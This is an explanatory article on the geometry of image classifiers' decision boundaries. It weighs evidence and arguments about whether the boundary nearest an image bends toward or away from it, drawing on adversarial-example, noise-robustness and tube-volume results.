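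The result bears on curvature because, by a theorem in geometry, a closed, connected region that is locally convex at every boundary point is convex as a whole. If the class regions are connected, as the path experiments indicate, then their boundaries can't be locally convex everywhere. The theorem covers creased surfaces as well as smooth ones, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a step length. The test could also have counted against the curvature result, because convex regions can't have negatively curved boundaries, seen from inside. If blends had never lost their label, that would have been hard to reconcile with negative curvature near almost every image.

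But this support is limited, because the blends don't show where the boundary bends inward, and only the direct measurements cover the boundary point nearest a photograph. Two photographs are typically about as far apart as the length of an image vector, which is hundreds of times the distance from a photograph to GoogLeNet's nearest boundary point, so a blend probes regions far from any photograph. A class region could fail the test because of distant inward bends and still have a positively curved boundary close to its images.

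### Newer networks

The networks in these measurements are old. LeNet dates from the 1990s, NiN from 2013, and the three networks in the detector experiment from around 2012 to 2014. Image classification has since moved to residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, and to vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the sign test on either kind of network.

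The preprint describes the negative bias as repeatable "across a wide range of networks and datasets". The conference version names LeNet, NiN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and argues that the bias isn't an artefact of the experimental setting because it is consistent across them. This consistency rules out a quirk of one network or one set of photographs, but it doesn't replace a measurement by another group with its own code. Jetley and colleagues come closest to such a measurement, but they used code that Moosavi-Dezfooli supplied, and they cite the preprint for the reversal of sign between natural and perturbed images without testing it again.

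The most relevant recent measurements give the amount of bending but not its sign. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated boundary curvature for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using only their output labels. At each step of an attack, the method takes a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space and approximates the boundary in that slice with a circle. It needs no derivatives, so it avoids the difficulty with ReLUs. The boundaries of ordinary networks were more sharply curved than those of networks that resist attacks. But the estimate is one over the circle's radius, which is positive whichever way the boundary bends. Each estimate also covers only one slice, at a point along the attack's path, whereas a mean curvature averages over all the tangent directions at the nearest boundary point.

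*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports curvature for 1,000 ImageNet images, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss as a substitute for the boundary's curvature. The largest eigenvalue doesn't determine the sign of the mean. In the example with 20 curvatures of +1 and 51 of −1, the largest is +1 and the mean is negative. The curvature profile of a ResNet-18 that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce in their review also describes the loss rather than the boundary.

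*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates the size of a network's decision boundary from the volume of a thin layer around it. Repeating the estimate with layers of different thickness may provide a way to measure curvature, but the paper leaves this to future work.

Other researchers have since examined the study's findings on connected regions more closely. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that in trained networks, nearly straight paths generally connect images with similar predictions. They conjecture that this connectivity is a geometric effect of high dimensions that occurs even before training. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends the test from paths to loops by testing whether a loop inside a class region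 can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Neither result determines the sign of the curvature, because a connected region without holes can have a boundary that bends either way.

Repeating the sign test would take little compute by current standards, at two gradient computations per random direction. Using vision transformers would also avoid the problem of flat pieces, because they generally use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Their score differences therefore have true second derivatives, and software can compute the product Hv exactly without choosing a step length.

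## Why positive curvature seems more likely in high dimensions

Three geometric arguments suggest that the boundary nearest an image should bend around it, the opposite of what Fawzi and colleagues measured. No one appears to have published this as a prediction, so all three arguments are reconstructions from standard geometry.

Published theory mostly started by assuming a flat boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) notes that several earlier explanations of noise and adversarial perturbations did this, and its own analysis starts the same way. The theory of universal perturbations also uses positive curvature, which Jetley and colleagues illustrate with a drawing. If the boundary lies inside an arc that bends around the image, any step long enough to cross the arc must also cross the boundary. But this argument requires positive curvature only in the direction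 of the step, so it doesn't determine the sign of the mean curvature.

### A class as a small closed region

One argument starts from how rare recognisable pictures are:

1. Nearly all of input space is static. Pictures of cats are a tiny, bounded part of it.
2. The region labelled "cat" covers roughly those pictures, so it is bounded too.
3. A bounded region has a closed boundary, like the skin of a balloon, and a closed surface bends around what it contains.
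4. The boundary near a picture of a cat therefore has positive curvature.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) models such a class region as a ball of radius 1 in many dimensions, with inputs spread evenly through it, and moves every input by the same step. The inputs that stay inside are those in the overlap between the ball and a shifted copy of it. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of 0.1 leaves so little overlap that about 99.4 per cent of the inputs end up outside the ball. This is true for a step in any direction, including a random one, so a ball-shaped region can tolerate noise only if it is very large compared with the noise.

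Step 2 is wrong for real classifiers. The class regions fill the whole input space, including images of static, so at least one region must be unbounded. If we count only valid images, every region is bounded, but partly by the limits of the pixel range, which aren't decision boundaries.

The boundary between two classes of data need not be closed, even when each class is small and round. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1, with the centres a short distance apart. Without further knowledge of the data, the most accurate classifier separates them with a plane halfway between the centres.

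Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 either. A closed boundary must have positive curvature somewhere. If a large sphere enclosing the region shrinks until it touches the region, the boundary at the point of contact lies inside the sphere and so bends at least as sharply as the sphere in every direction. But this point is at an extremity of the region and may be far from any image.

Elsewhere the boundary can bend the other way. A piece of Swiss cheese is bounded, yet most of its surface can be the walls of bubbles, which bend away from the cheese. If the wrong labels near a cat picture occupy bubble-like regions, the curvature there is negative. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) interprets the measurements similarly, as a sign that class regions are highly non-convex.

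A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, raises a different doubt about round categories. The reader wouldn't expect profitable business plans to form an ellipsoid around an ideal plan, because a tiny change to a plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds.

### A linear last layer

The standard design of a classifier seems to rule out negative curvature. Its final layer is linear, which makes each class region convex in feature space, and the boundary of a convex region never bends away from a point inside it. Feature space also seems the right place to examine the boundary, because training adjusts the earlier layers until a linear layer can separate the classes. In the discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, two readers describe deep networks as stretching and twisting their inputs until simple cuts are enough.

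Even in feature space, this argument doesn't imply positive curvature, because the boundary between two classes is flat there. A class's boundary bends only at the creases between flat pieces, where the class borders more than one other class.

The more serious problem is that the map from inputs to features isn't linear, so a region that is convex in feature space need not be convex in input space. With F again as the other class's score minus the own class's, F(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. The second derivative of F in a direction v is

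vᵀHv = w₁vᵀH₁v + w₂vᵀH₂v + …

where Hₖ is the Hessian of feature k. If the features were linear functions of the input, every Hₖ would be zero and the boundary would be flat. Otherwise the sum can have either sign, depending on how each feature bends and on the sign of its weight.

A boundary that is straight in feature space can have positive or negative curvature in input space. Suppose that an image is at the origin of a two-dimensional input space with coordinates x₁ and x₂, and that the network computes the features φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₂². The line φ₁ = 1 + φ₂/2 in feature space becomes the parabola x₁ = 1 + x₂²/2 in input space, which bends away from the image with curvature −1 at its nearest point. The line φ₁ = 1 − φ₂/2 becomes the parabola x₁ = 1 − x₂²/2, which bends around the image with curvature +1 at its nearest point.

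Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to classify points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Its hidden units square their inputs, and a linear layer adds up the results. The decision boundary is flat in the space of hidden units but an ellipsoid in input space, so its curvature is positive when seen from the inner class and negative when seen from the outer one.

In a piecewise linear network, the convexity argument holds inside each piece. The features are linear there, so the part of a class region within one piece is convex. The boundary bends where it passes from one piece to the next, and it can bend in either direction.

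### Volume and the reach of noise

The strongest case for positive curvature comes from volume:

1. Adversarial examples lie very close to almost every image, and attacks find them easily.
2. The regions with wrong labels therefore take up an appreciable share of the space around an image. In 2016, Tabacof and Valle found that adversarial examples fill dense regions instead of being isolated points.
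3. Gaussian noise samples the space around an image, so noisy copies should fall into these regions fairly often.
4. In thousands of dimensions, noise much longer than the distance to the boundary, but much shorter than √d times that distance, crosses it often only if the boundary bends around the image.
5. The nearest boundary should therefore have positive mean curvature.

The reason for step 4 is that nearly all the room near a curved boundary is on its outer side. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* builds on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939, which relates the volume of a layer around a surface to the surface's curvature. Take a sphere of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions. A parallel sphere 0.2 further out has about 10²⁶ times its surface area, while one 0.2 further in has only about 10⁻²⁷ times. A wrong-label region with a lot of volume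 close to an image should thus lie outside the curve, with the image inside. (In a thin layer that covers both sides equally, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. Anyone who wanted to find the sign of the curvature from such layers would have to measure the two sides separately.)

The effect on noise follows from a short calculation. Put the image at the origin and its nearest boundary point at distance r along the first axis. Let the other axes follow the principal directions, with principal curvatures κᵢ. By the κt²/2 rule, the boundary near this point is approximately

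y₁ = r − ½Σκᵢyᵢ²

where the sum runs over the d − 1 directions along the boundary. If noise moves the image to y, the noisy copy is across the boundary when y₁ + ½Σκᵢyᵢ² is greater than r. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, each yᵢ² averages σ², so the sum term averages ½σ²(d − 1)κ̄, where κ̄ is the mean curvature. The noise therefore behaves as if the boundary were flat and lay at an effective distance of

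r − ½σ²(d − 1)κ̄

Only the component y₁ has to cover this distance, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Take d = 3,072, r = 0.2 and noise of length 2, which is ten times the distance to the boundary. Then σ is 2/√3,072, or about 0.036, and the results are:

| Mean curvature | Effective distance | Noisy copies that cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.00 | about half |
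| +0.05 | 0.10 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 0 | 0.20 | about 1.5 in 100 million |
| −0.1 | 0.40 | about 1 in 10²⁸ |

Pythagoras' theorem confirms the first and last rows. With a curvature of +0.1 in every direction, the boundary is a sphere of radius 10 and the image is inside it, 9.8 from the centre. The noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the image, so a noisy copy is about √(9.8² + 2²) = 10.00 from the centre, which is on the boundary. With a curvature of −0.1, the image is outside the sphere, 10.2 from the centre. A noisy copy is then about √(10.2² + 2²) = 10.39 from the centre, almost twice as far from the boundary as the image.

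Replacing the sum with its average makes little difference. If all the principal curvatures are −0.1, allowing for the variation in the sum raises the chance in the last row about threefold, but it stays very small. In the earlier example with 20 principal curvatures of +1 and 51 of −1, the sum term has a standard deviation of about 0.008, well below the 0.036 of y₁.

The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues show the same asymmetry. A point on the inner sphere is 0.15 from the ideal boundary, and random noise longer than about 0.57 usually carries it across. A point on the outer sphere is just as close to the boundary, but random noise almost always moves it further away.

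### How much noise real images tolerate

The volume argument predicts that noisy copies of an image will often get a wrong label, but in tests of real networks they rarely do, even when the noise is many times longer than the adversarial perturbation. Sutton and colleagues tested almost exactly the case in the table. They made 45 two-class problems out of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, trained a convolutional network on each, and found an adversarial perturbation for as many images as they could. They then tested each of these images with 2,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths, up to ten times the length of the adversarial one.

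Perturbations ten times the adversarial length would have changed the label in about 1,000 of the 2,000 trials near a boundary with the positive curvature in the table's first row, but almost never near a flat one. In the aeroplane-and-cat problem, which Sutton and colleagues present as broadly representative, even the longest perturbations rarely changed the label, although they made the aeroplane hard to recognise. Sutton and colleagues call this combination of vulnerability to attack and tolerance of noise the "paradox of apparent stability".

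Their model of two overlapping balls reproduces this with a flat boundary. Suppose each centre is 0.05 from the boundary and the data fill the balls evenly. In 10,000 dimensions, most points are also about 0.05 from the boundary, so a perturbation slightly longer than that can change the label of most points. But by their theorem, random perturbations of up to 0.5, ten times as long, change the label at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for some curved boundaries.

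Such rare errors are also hard to find by adding noise during testing or training. With the flat boundary in the table, it would take about 67 million noisy copies of one image, on average, to produce one error. Sutton and colleagues report that adding even large random noise during training did little to reduce their networks' vulnerability to attack and made the networks much less accurate.

The 2016 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues puts exact limits on the √(d/m) rule for random subspaces. If the boundaries with all nearby classes have small enough curvature, then with high probability the smallest perturbation that works within the subspace is between

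0.875√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r(x)‖ and 1.45√ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r(x)‖

long. Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the required level of confidence, but not on d. In the case that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both are between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250.

The bounds are much looser for a single random direction (m = 1), because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. For a flat boundary, half of all random lines meet it within a distance of about 1.5√d ‖r(x)‖.

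On real networks, the measured lengths fit the rule closely. Fawzi and colleagues divided the length of the smallest perturbation they found in each random subspace by √(d/m)‖r(x)‖ and averaged over 1,000 images. When the subspace had a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the average ratio was 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 for VGG-19 on ImageNet. Appreciable positive mean curvature would tend to push the ratios below 1. They could be slightly above 1 because of slight negative curvature or because the search sometimes missed the smallest perturbation.

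The theorem uses unsigned curvature, so it doesn't distinguish positive curvature from negative. A related model in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) doesn't either, because it requires the boundary near an image to lie between two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent plane, and a boundary that bends slightly in either direction can fit between them.

### Comparing noise errors with the flat prediction

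Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made a more sensitive comparison by using noise large enough to cause errors in a measurable share of noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the share of errors determines its distance. A normally distributed value is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1 per cent of the time, so if 1 per cent of noisy copies are errors, the boundary is 2.33σ away. For CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, but a 1 per cent error rate implies an error only 0.23 from the original image.

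For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produces 1 per cent errors and then searched for the nearest error with a gradient-based attack. They did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images were close to the flat prediction. Under the quadratic model, the distance should instead be

r = 2.33σ + ½σ²(d − 1)κ̄

At r = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, a flat boundary gives a 1 per cent error rate when σ is about 0.086. At that noise level, a mean curvature of only +0.005 would increase the distance by 0.057, or more than a quarter. The close fit therefore suggests that any positive mean curvature is very small over the distances the noise covers.

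The fit is also evidence against small ball-shaped class regions. At σ = 0.086, the noise has a length of about 4.8. If an image lies 0.2 inside the surface of a ball, half of its noisy copies would keep its label only if the ball had a radius of about 57. That is about twice the radius of a ball that contains all valid CIFAR-10 images, which have pixel values from 0 to 1 and fit inside a radius of 28.

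Individual images can depart from the flat prediction in either direction, and Ford and colleagues illustrate two of them:

- For a CIFAR-10 image, the flat model predicts an error labelled "frog" at distance 0.081, but the attack found one only at 0.159. (The caption gives the share of noise errors as 0.21 per cent. A distance of 0.081 fits about 2.1 per cent, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.)
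- For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model predicts an error labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

A boundary further away than predicted suggests positive curvature, and a nearer one suggests negative curvature. But the attack gives only an upper limit on the true distance, so a better attack could find a nearer boundary. That could remove the discrepancy for the CIFAR-10 image but could only widen the one for the panda.

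Noise can provide evidence against positive curvature more easily than it can establish negative curvature. A patch of boundary that bends around a nearby image must cause errors once the noise is long enough, whereas one that bends away may cause almost none at any noise level. With r = 0.2 and a mean curvature of −0.1, the chance of crossing peaks at about 1 in 10²⁸, when the noise has a length of about 2. Any errors must then come from other parts of the boundary, so a noise error rate that matches the flat prediction doesn't show that the nearest patch is flat. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues make a related observation about two-dimensional slices through an image. In most slices along random directions, the boundary looks far away, whatever its shape in the directions an attack would use.

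The evidence against positive curvature is weaker over longer distances. Bell and colleagues measured the persistence of MNIST images, which is the largest noise level up to which a chosen share of noisy copies keep the image's label. They set that share at 70 per cent. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, persistence averaged 0.73 per pixel, while adversarial perturbations averaged 0.087. Noise therefore had to be about eight times as long as an adversarial perturbation to change the label of 30 per cent of the copies.

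A single flat boundary would allow noise about 53 times as long as the attack's perturbation. Much of the difference may arise because a digit has nine other classes around it. Nine flat boundaries at equal distances in unrelated directions would reduce the ratio to about 16. The remaining factor of two could be because the attack's perturbations were longer than necessary or because the boundary bends around the digits at long range. Noise of 0.73 per pixel has a length of about 20, and two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart, so the result depends on the boundary far from the digit as well as the patch closest to it.

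### Errors that are close to every point but fill almost no volume

Classifiers tolerate noise, so the volume argument must be wrong. The spheres experiment shows that the mistake is in step 2, which assumes that errors close to almost every image must fill an appreciable share of the surrounding space. In high dimensions, errors can be that close and still fill a negligible share.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs on their two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, using 50 million random points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

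Slices through the input space show how this is possible. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary ran close to the ideal sphere between the two classes. In a slice along two directions the attack found, the network mislabelled every point on the outer sphere. Random points almost never lie near such a slice, so these errors had no visible effect on the test.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that even very rare errors must be close to most points. Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

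Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1 per cent this number is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The bound holds for any classifier, however it arranges its errors.

For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere that a flat plane cuts off. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size have the least area close to them. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a cap covering 1 per cent of it reaches almost to the equator and comes close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever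 they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the maximum set by a cap.

Ford and colleagues applied the corresponding inequality for Gaussian noise to real images. If a fixed share of an image's noisy copies is misclassified, the typical distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is greatest when a flat boundary separates the errors from the rest. For the five networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this distance was close to the maximum. At the scale of the noise, the networks' errors are therefore arranged much as they would be behind a flat boundary.

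The network with squaring units rarely makes errors, even though its boundary is wrong in most directions. The boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it separates the spheres perfectly only if every semi-axis is between 1 and 1.3 long. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its axes were outside this range. (The text gives 325 of the 500 and a figure caption gives 394, with different estimated error rates, so the numbers may come from different training runs.) Errors are rare because a random point has a small component along every axis, and the axes that are too long largely offset those that are too short.

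When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect boundary and continued training, the average loss fell but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. An ellipsoidal boundary bends around the inner class and away from the outer class at every point. A semi-axis shorter than 1 produces errors on the inner sphere, and one longer than 1.3 produces errors on the outer sphere. Adversarial examples can therefore occur with either sign of curvature.

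## Why the nearest boundary point tends to be negatively curved

The negative curvature that Fawzi and colleagues measured may be a selection effect. In a space of thousands of dimensions, far more points lie close to the outside of a bulge than to the inside of a hollow, so the boundary nearest an input will usually be a bulge. This would happen even if the network had learned nothing special. No published source appears to make this argument for classifiers. It is derived here from a classical formula for volumes and assumes that inputs are spread evenly, which real images are not.

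### Every patch has two sides

The mean curvature of any patch of boundary changes sign when the patch is viewed from the other side. If boundary points are chosen at random in proportion to area, and the viewing side is chosen by coin toss, positive and negative mean curvature will therefore come up equally often, whatever the boundary's shape. Any bias towards one sign must come from which patches are nearest to the inputs and which side the inputs are on.

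A sheet of corrugated iron shows how points on both sides of a boundary can face negative curvature. For a point well above the sheet, the nearest part is a ridge, which bulges up towards the point. For a point well below, it is the bottom of a valley, which bulges down towards the point. Both points face negative curvature, although the sheet has the same shape on both sides. Similarly, images of cats and trucks can both face negatively curved patches of the decision boundary, because each image is usually nearest to a patch that bulges towards it.

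### A limit on positive curvature

Let z be the boundary point nearest to an image, at distance r. Take a short step of length t sideways from z in a principal direction with curvature κ. By the κt²/2 rule, the boundary there has moved κt²/2 towards the image, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared distance from the image is about

(r − κt²/2)² + t² ≈ r² + (1 − rκ)t²

If κ is greater than 1/r, this is less than r², and z isn't the nearest point. So no principal curvature at a nearest boundary point can exceed 1/r, though it can be arbitrarily negative.

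Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 definition of curvature, which uses balls that touch the boundary, gives the same limit. The ball of radius r around the image touches the boundary at z without crossing it, so the largest such ball on that side has a radius of at least r.

On a corrugated sheet with ridges 10 cm apart and 2 cm higher than the valley bottoms, each valley bottom curves like a circle with a radius of about 2.5 cm. From any point more than about 2.5 cm higher than the valley bottoms, some other part of the sheet is closer than any valley bottom.

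The limit is even stricter for ReLU networks, whose boundaries have flat facets and sharp creases. A crease that bends around the image has, in effect, infinite curvature, so it can never contain the nearest point, whereas a crease that bends away can be nearest to a whole wedge of points. For the earlier polygon with 1,000 sides and a radius of 1, a corner is the nearest boundary point for about one in six of the points 0.2 outside and for none of the points inside.

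For a smooth boundary, the limit rules out very little. At r = 0.2 the limit is 5, while the mean curvatures that matter in thousands of dimensions are hundredths or less. A bias at that scale comes instead from the amount of space near each patch of the boundary.

### How much space lies nearest to each patch

Move every point of a small patch a distance r along the perpendicular, all towards the same side. On a circle of radius R, an arc that moves inwards shrinks by a factor of 1 − r/R, and one that moves outwards grows by a factor of 1 + r/R. Both factors equal 1 − rκ, because κ is 1/R from inside the circle and −1/R from outside. In d dimensions, the patch shrinks or grows separately along each principal direction, so its area changes by the factor

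∏(1 − rκᵢ) = (1 − rκ₁)(1 − rκ₂)…(1 − rκ_{d−1})

The points at distance r from the patch on that side fill a volume proportional to this product. If any κᵢ reaches 1/r, neighbouring perpendiculars meet and the volume shrinks to zero.

This product is the main ingredient of Weyl's tube formula for the volume of a layer around a surface. *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties* (Lotz, 2012) gives a complete proof. The formula adds the volumes on both sides of the surface, which cancels the effect of the curvature's sign, so the selection argument uses the product for each side separately.

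A thin layer around a sphere can have far more volume outside the sphere than inside it. By Lotz's version of the formula, the layer within ε of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has a total volume proportional to (1 + ε)ⁿ − (1 − ε)ⁿ. In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.01, the two terms are about 145 and 0.007. The ball itself has a volume of 1 in the same units, so the part of the layer outside the sphere has a volume of about 144 and the part inside about 0.99. If points are spread evenly through this layer, 99.3 per cent of them are outside the sphere, where its curvature is negative.

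The same happens near a small patch. If d = 3,072, r = 0.2 and the patch has the same curvature in every direction, a curvature of −0.01 gives a factor of 1.002³⁰⁷¹, or about 460. A curvature of +0.01 gives a factor of 0.998³⁰⁷¹, or about 0.002. At this distance, about 200,000 times as much volume lies nearest to the negatively curved patch as to a positively curved patch of equal area.

This ratio is so large because of the number of dimensions. Each direction contributes a factor of only 1.002/0.998, or about 1.004, but there are 3,071 of them to multiply together. With the same curvatures and the same distance, the ratio in other input spaces would be:

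| Input space | Dimensions | Volume nearest to the −0.01 patch, relative to the +0.01 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary space | 3 | 1.008 |
| MNIST | 784 | about 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 216,000 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 10²⁶¹ |

(The last row shows how fast the effect grows. It isn't an estimate for real ImageNet networks, whose boundaries may be much flatter.)

For patches of mean curvature −m and +m, the ratio is close to e^{2r(d−1)m}, so it depends more on the sum of the curvatures than on how they are divided among directions. In the earlier example with 20 principal curvatures of +1, 51 of −1 and 3,000 of zero, the mean is also close to −0.01. The volume of points whose nearest boundary point lies on the patch is about 290,000 times as large on the side from which the patch's mean curvature is negative as on the other side.

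The separate factors of 460 and 0.002 are less typical, because few patches bend equally in every direction. Uneven bending reduces the volume on both sides. A patch with 100 curvatures of +1 and 100 of −1 has a mean curvature of zero, but at r = 0.2 the volume of points nearest to it is about a sixtieth of that for a flat patch of the same size. Selecting the nearest boundary point therefore also favours patches that bend little, which may contribute to the flatness of the measured profile.

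Very little curvature can produce a bias as strong as the measured one. Suppose half of the patches have mean curvature +m, half have −m, and they are otherwise alike. For 97 per cent of evenly spread inputs to face a negative patch at r = 0.2, m must be 0.0028, which is the curvature of a sphere with a radius about 1,770 times the distance to the boundary. In the noise calculation, this much curvature changes the distance that fits a 1 per cent error rate by only about a sixth. A boundary can therefore appear nearly flat in noise tests even if the curvature of the nearest patches is strongly biased in sign.

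The volume calculation assumes that a point at the end of a perpendicular is still nearest to the patch where the perpendicular starts. If the perpendicular is too long, another part of the boundary is closer. Lotz calls the greatest length before this happens the critical radius, and beyond it his formula gives only an upper limit on the volume. *Convergence of the Reach for a Sequence of Gaussian-Embedded Manifolds* (2015) likewise notes that Weyl's formula fails beyond a distance called the reach of the surface. The ratio of 200,000 is therefore reliable only for patches where no other part of the boundary is closer to the ends of the perpendiculars.

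The closest published work, Lezeau and Lotz's *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026), uses such volumes to prove upper bounds on the probability that an input lies within a given distance of the decision boundary. The bounds apply to networks with smooth activation functions and inputs drawn uniformly from a ball or from a Gaussian distribution. They cover both sides of the boundary together and ignore the signs of the curvatures, so they can't show a bias toward negative curvature.

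### Images are not spread evenly

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* notes that researchers usually assume training images come from a surface of much lower dimension within a small region of the space. The number of images facing a patch of the boundary depends on both the volume facing it and the density of images in that volume. If images were 200,000 times as dense opposite hollows as opposite bulges, the difference in density would cancel the difference in volume.

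In the problem with two concentric spheres, the arrangement of the data overrides the volume effect. In 500 dimensions, the outer sphere has about 10⁵⁷ times the area of the inner one, so if points were spread evenly over the combined area of both spheres, nearly all of them would be outside the ideal boundary. But if half of the data points belong to the inner class, half of them face positive curvature.

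The effect is also weaker if inputs vary in only a few directions. When an input moves sideways by a small distance s in a principal direction, its nearest boundary point moves by s/(1 − rκ). The nearest point therefore moves more slowly than the input along a bulge and faster along a hollow, so a moving input spends more of its path opposite bulges. This holds for a surface of any dimension, but only the directions in which the inputs vary contribute factors to the product. With 30 such directions, r = 0.2 and curvatures of −0.01 and +0.01, the ratio is 1.13 instead of 216,000. A ratio of about 200,000 would require curvatures of about −1 and +1 in all 30 directions.

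The 1/r limit doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs, because it applies to each input separately. The volume effect holds even if images are spread somewhat unevenly, as long as they are, on average, about as dense opposite hollows as opposite bulges, and vary in enough directions along which the boundary bends. Both conditions are plausible for photographs, but neither has been established.

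Training fits the boundary to the images, which is the main reason to think density and shape may be related. This could strengthen or weaken the bias. In the dimpled manifold model, for example, training pushes the boundary away from each training image, forming a shallow dent that would bend around the image.

The selection effect may also explain why the curvature detector became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues lengthened the perturbations. DeepFool puts an image inside the tip of a bulge, where evenly spread points would rarely be. A longer perturbation pushes the image deeper into the other class region, where it is more like an ordinary point, so its nearest patch of boundary may again be negatively curved. Other differences between distant patches could also have made the detector less accurate.

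### Whether the bias needs training

A network with random weights hasn't been fitted to any images. If its nearest boundary points are also mostly negatively curved, training isn't necessary for this tendency.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied the decision boundaries of deep networks whose weights were drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. The networks used the smooth activation function tanh and had a linear classifier on the last layer. Large weights make two nearby inputs move apart from layer to layer, which Poole and colleagues call chaotic behaviour, while small weights make them more alike. Their simulations used layers of 1,000 units, mostly with weights large enough for chaos.

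Poole and colleagues traced the decision boundary, which is flat in the last layer, back through the network to see how it curves in earlier layers. Averaged over points on the boundary, the four largest principal curvatures grew exponentially more positive with the number of layers traced back, and the four smallest grew exponentially more negative. A deep network's boundary can therefore have strong positive and negative curvature before any training.

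Random networks are a good test of the selection effect because they have two symmetries. First, reversing the signs of the final layer's weights and constant swaps the two labels without moving the boundary. If both versions are equally likely, each class is equally likely to be inside the bulges. The second symmetry applies to fully connected networks with Gaussian weights in the first layer. All rotations of these weights are equally likely, so over many random networks, a photograph is as likely to face a bulge as any other input of the same length. The concentration of photographs in a small region therefore doesn't affect the average, and the volume argument should apply to them almost as it does to evenly spread points.

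This is a reason to expect some negative bias in untrained networks, but it doesn't predict how much. The bias depends on the distance to the boundary, r, multiplied by the sum of all the curvatures, and Poole and colleagues reported only the extreme curvatures. Extra layers could also bring the boundary closer to the inputs, and the smaller r would offset some of the growth in curvature.

Their measurements can't show whether this bias exists. They found boundary points by starting from random inputs and minimising the squared score difference until it reached zero, which doesn't necessarily lead to the nearest boundary point. They also defined the sign of the curvature by the direction in which the score increases, regardless of which side the search started from, so averaging over starting points on both sides would cancel a bias towards bulges even if every search ended on one.

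### The measurement that would decide

The deciding experiment would repeat the sign test of Fawzi and colleagues with random points as well as photographs, and on untrained networks as well as trained ones. The two explanations predict different results:

| Network and inputs | If selection causes the bias | If training causes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, photographs | mostly negative | mostly negative |
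| Trained, random points | mostly negative | probably weaker or absent |
| Untrained, photographs | mostly negative | about half negative |
| Untrained, random points | mostly negative | about half negative |

No one appears to have published results for any row except the first. A mixed result is also possible. For example, the share could be 70 per cent in untrained networks and rise to 97 per cent with training.

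The groups in this comparison should have similar values of r, or at least the analysis should allow for the difference, because selection is stronger at greater distances. An untrained network may give nearly every input the same label, leaving hardly any boundary to measure until someone adjusts the scores. Random points also cause a numerical problem. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* found that in heavily trained networks, the computed gradient of the loss was zero at many points away from the boundary. A search that follows the raw score differences would avoid at least the part of this problem that softmax causes.

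Existing comparisons of trained and untrained networks concern other properties, but they show that training can change the geometry considerably. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* tried to fill loops inside class regions with surfaces that keep the same label. Within a fixed budget, the method filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained networks with adjusted mean scores. Before any repairs, an average of 82 per cent of the sampled points on the first trial surface had the right label in trained networks, against 7 per cent in untrained ones. Untrained class regions therefore seem to be more intricate, which could mean that the nearest boundary point is selected from among more bulges and hollows.

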